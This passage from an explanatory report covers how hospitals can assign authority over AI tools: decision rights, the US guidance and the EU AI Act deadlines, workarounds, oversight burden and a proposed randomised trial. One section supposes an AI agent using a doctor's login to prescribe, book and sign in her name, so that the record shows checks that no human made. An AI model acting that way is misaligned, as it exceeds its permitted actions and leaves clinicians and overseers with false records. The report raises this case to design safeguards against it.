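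Without a comparison, hospitals have to assign each decision according to the knowledge it needs. A central committee is better placed to negotiate over patient data, as CommonSpirit did with its scribe vendor, while surgical ward staff know better whether a discharge draft omits details their patients need. The IHI's *AI Governance*, which draws on leaders from ten health care organisations convened by a US patient safety institute, recommends "central coordination with local accountability". For the discharge tool, the central committee could decide on data, security and forbidden uses, and each department could decide whether to adopt the permitted uses.

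Mixed authority creates a new risk that each side assumes the other is responsible. The hospital can reduce this risk by letting either side stop the tool but requiring both to agree before restarting it. It also needs to name someone to settle disputes.

*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of published frameworks, found proposals for specialist panels under an executive committee. It suggests that hospitals need a larger governance structure for AI they build than for AI they buy. That is reasonable for development, but a bought tool can change without the hospital deciding to change it, so the staff responsible for it may need more time for updates.

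### What the guidance and the law settle

Under the September 2025 guidance from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, a hospital should have a formal governance structure led by at least one designated person with suitable technical expertise. Its leaders should keep the board informed about how staff use AI and its results. Hospital policies should identify who monitors AI tools, and staff should know where to find the rules. The guidance does not specify who can stop a tool at night or who must check each output.

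In May 2026, the coalition, known as CHAI, added detail by releasing playbooks in eight areas, developed with help from more than 150 health AI leaders (CHAI, 2026). CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026) outlines their guidance on decision rights, escalation and ways to override a decision. CHAI also recommends a tiered list of acceptable uses, an owner for the AI policy, an annual review and criteria for retiring tools. These elements are close to those in the discharge tool's mandate, but each hospital still has to name the people responsible.

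The Joint Commission's voluntary certification followed in June. It covers governance, data management, bias, monitoring and training, but does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn it. Patients there can infer that the organisation has a process for overseeing AI, but not that a particular tool is accurate.

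The EU AI Act goes further by making oversight a legal duty. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Article 26(2) requires deployers, the organisations that use high-risk AI systems, to assign competent people to oversee them. Deployers must also inform individuals about AI use and inform or consult workers (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026)).

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices is now 2 August 2028 (Holistic AI, *The EU AI Act's deadline moved to 2027. Yours didn't*). The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include the deployers' duties.

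A tool that only drafts discharge summaries would probably not be high-risk, but the vendor's treatment suggestions could change that by making it a medical device. Updates also matter for stand-alone high-risk systems already on the market before December 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new requirements will apply to those systems only if someone substantially modifies them after that date.

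| Question | US guidance and playbooks | EU duty to assign overseers | What the hospital must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may permit a use? | A governance structure with defined decision rights | Leaves this open | Which people decide, and which uses they allow |
| Who must check it? | People whom the policy makes responsible for monitoring | Competent people with authority | Who checks each output, and how much time they get |
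| Who can stop it? | People on the hospital's escalation and override paths | Overseers with the power to override | Names, triggers and night cover |
| Who answers for the result? | People with assigned roles | Leaves this open | How responsibility divides between clinicians, owners and executives |

### Treating workarounds as information

A clear mandate can still get in the way of care. Managers can find out whether it does by watching people work and recording the obstacle behind each workaround. They can then decide whether to fix the tool, change the rule or enforce it. Observation can reveal a lot even when staff know they are being watched. The Dutch nurses used workarounds for most doses with a student standing beside them.

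Suppose the pharmacist watches 40 discharges and sees three kinds of bypass.

| What she saw | Obstacle | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors pasted records into an outside chatbot | The approved tool failed on stays longer than three weeks | Fix the tool |
| Nurses sent patients home with unsigned summaries | Only the discharging doctor could sign, and she was in a clinic | Change the rule so that another doctor who knows the patient can sign |
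| A doctor used the drafting tool for treatment advice | None, and the owner had already explained the risk to him | Enforce the rule |

The hospital still needs to act urgently on the first two rows to protect patients, because pasting records into a chatbot can breach confidentiality even when staff have a good reason. But if it disciplined everyone the pharmacist saw using a workaround, staff would probably hide their workarounds on her next visit.

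Computer logs can help managers decide which alerts to review. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital where one alert about unverified medicines appeared 303,166 times in six months and staff took no action 99% of the time. A panel of more than 30 specialists discussed why the hospital needed its most overridden alerts, why staff overrode them and whether the alerts needed more work. Punishing individuals would make little sense when the override rate is that high.

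The fault may lie outside the AI, in which case retraining the model won't fix it. At Rush University System for Health in Chicago, an AI agent gave out the wrong clinic hours. Staff discovered that clinics emailed changes to the marketing department, which emailed the website provider, so the published hours were always two or three days out of date (AMA's *AI moving fast health systems need guardrails*).

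Someone therefore needs the authority to order repairs across departments. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviews of AI failures modelled on the meetings where doctors discuss deaths and complications. The reviewers would be independent of the AI's developers and vendors and report to the hospital's safety or quality committee. They could assign corrective actions to clinical staff, IT and vendors, track those actions, and take problems that meet a set threshold to hospital leaders or regulators. Without the authority to order repairs, the owners of the discharge tool could log the same obstacle every month and never remove it.

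### Agents that use staff logins

Most of these rules assume that a person decides each step. A doctor might instead ask an AI agent to "sort out the discharge for bed 12". The agent could use her login to draft the summary, order medicines, book a follow-up appointment and sign everything in her name. The record would then show every check as complete, even though no human had made any of them.

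ChatEHR avoids part of this problem because it inherits each user's access to the record system (*Nikesh Kotecha on Blueprint for Trust*), so a nurse can't use it to open a record she couldn't otherwise see. But inherited access is too broad if the agent can act as well as read. A consultant may have permission to prescribe almost anything, but that doesn't justify giving her software the same permission.

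The hospital could give each agent its own identity, linked to the person who started it, so the log shows whether the agent or the person took each step. The discharge tool's agent could draft and book but never prescribe or sign. Its access would end with the doctor's shift, and the duty manager could cut it off sooner. These rules are untested, but they would also help in a case like the Ontario breach, where an app acted for a physician who had left the hospital the year before.

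WellSpan Health, which has nine hospitals in mainly rural and small communities, limits its phone agent to safety monitoring and contacting patients about overdue care. The agent handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month. The American Hospital Association reports that a person reviews every interaction before the agent gains more autonomy. If that covers every call, review at two minutes each would take about 4,700 hours a month, or the work of 29 full-time staff. Review on that scale could easily become a formality, so a narrow list of permitted actions may protect patients more reliably.

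### Bureaucracy and small hospitals

In an organisation with many tools, owners, lists and review dates could become the kind of paperwork that drives staff to unapproved tools. If each of CommonSpirit's 260 tools needed 16 hours of work a month, that would occupy 26 full-time staff. Slides from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and medicine, warn of overloaded governance committees and dashboards that nobody has the staff to act on.

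Hospitals can limit the burden of oversight by matching it to each tool's risk. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI suggest checking tools that inform clinical decisions frequently and administrative tools periodically, with existing quality and safety teams doing the work where possible. One owner could cover several scheduling tools. A named owner can also save time, because a doctor can call that person instead of writing to several committees. But if the owner has no protected hours and no power to stop the tool, the role becomes a formality, and the owner may just take the blame when something goes wrong.

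Small hospitals have a harder problem because much of the work doesn't shrink with the number of patients. If a hospital with three medical discharges a day bought the same discharge tool, it would save 15 hours of writing a month. Checking would take three hours and other tasks up to 16, including ten for monitoring, so the hospital could lose four hours. If five such hospitals shared the monitoring, each would spend two hours on it and six on local tasks, and would save four hours overall. But a shared sample of 40 summaries would include only eight from each hospital, so a fault at one hospital could go unnoticed for longer.

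*New guidance on responsible use of AI* warns that following the Joint Commission guidance will probably require substantial new investment, with continuous monitoring among the most expensive parts. CHAI offers small organisations free templates and suggests sharing services with peers. *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* describes a statewide hub in Minnesota that is studying what different health care organisations need and compiling resources for them. Even with templates to reduce the writing, each hospital still needs someone on site at night who can switch the tool off.

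### A trial of clearer authority

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on governing AI in American hospitals. Only 22 of 1,065 records met the review's criteria, and it identifies unclear accountability and unequal capacity for governance as two of the main gaps. A randomised trial could test whether staff bypass AI oversight less often when authority is clearer.

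Every ward in the trial would get the same discharge tool, training and time for checking. Half the wards, chosen at random, would also get a named owner, a list of uses, a stop procedure, a contact and a review date. The others would keep the hospital's general AI policy but have the same emergency switch-off, so that their patients would be no less safe. Giving both groups the tool would separate the effect of clear authority from the effect of having a useful tool.

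Researchers would have to apply the same definition of bypass to both groups, because staff on a ward without a list of uses have no list to violate. They could count summaries that doctors signed within ten seconds of opening the draft, requests for treatment advice, and, through anonymous surveys, the use of outside chatbots with patient data. They should also record how often staff used the approved tool, since a frightening mandate could reduce bypassing by discouraging staff from using the tool.

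The trial would need many wards. Suppose doctors sign 30% of summaries within ten seconds and the researchers hope to cut this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of evidence, the number of summaries in each group would be:

7.84 × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290

This formula treats every summary as independent, but summaries from the same ward resemble each other because the same doctors sign them. With 100 summaries per ward and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the number rises by a factor of:

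1 + (100 − 1) × 0.05 = 5.95

The researchers would then need about 1,730 summaries from 18 wards in each group, or 36 wards altogether. Few hospitals have that many suitable wards, so several hospitals would have to take part. Doctors who rotate between wards could apply the new rules in the comparison wards, which would hide some of the effect. Randomising whole departments or hospitals could reduce this problem, but it would require even more sites.

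The researchers should also log the hours that owners, contacts and managers spend. If clear mandates don't affect bypassing, hospitals might do better to spend those hours on giving doctors time to check.
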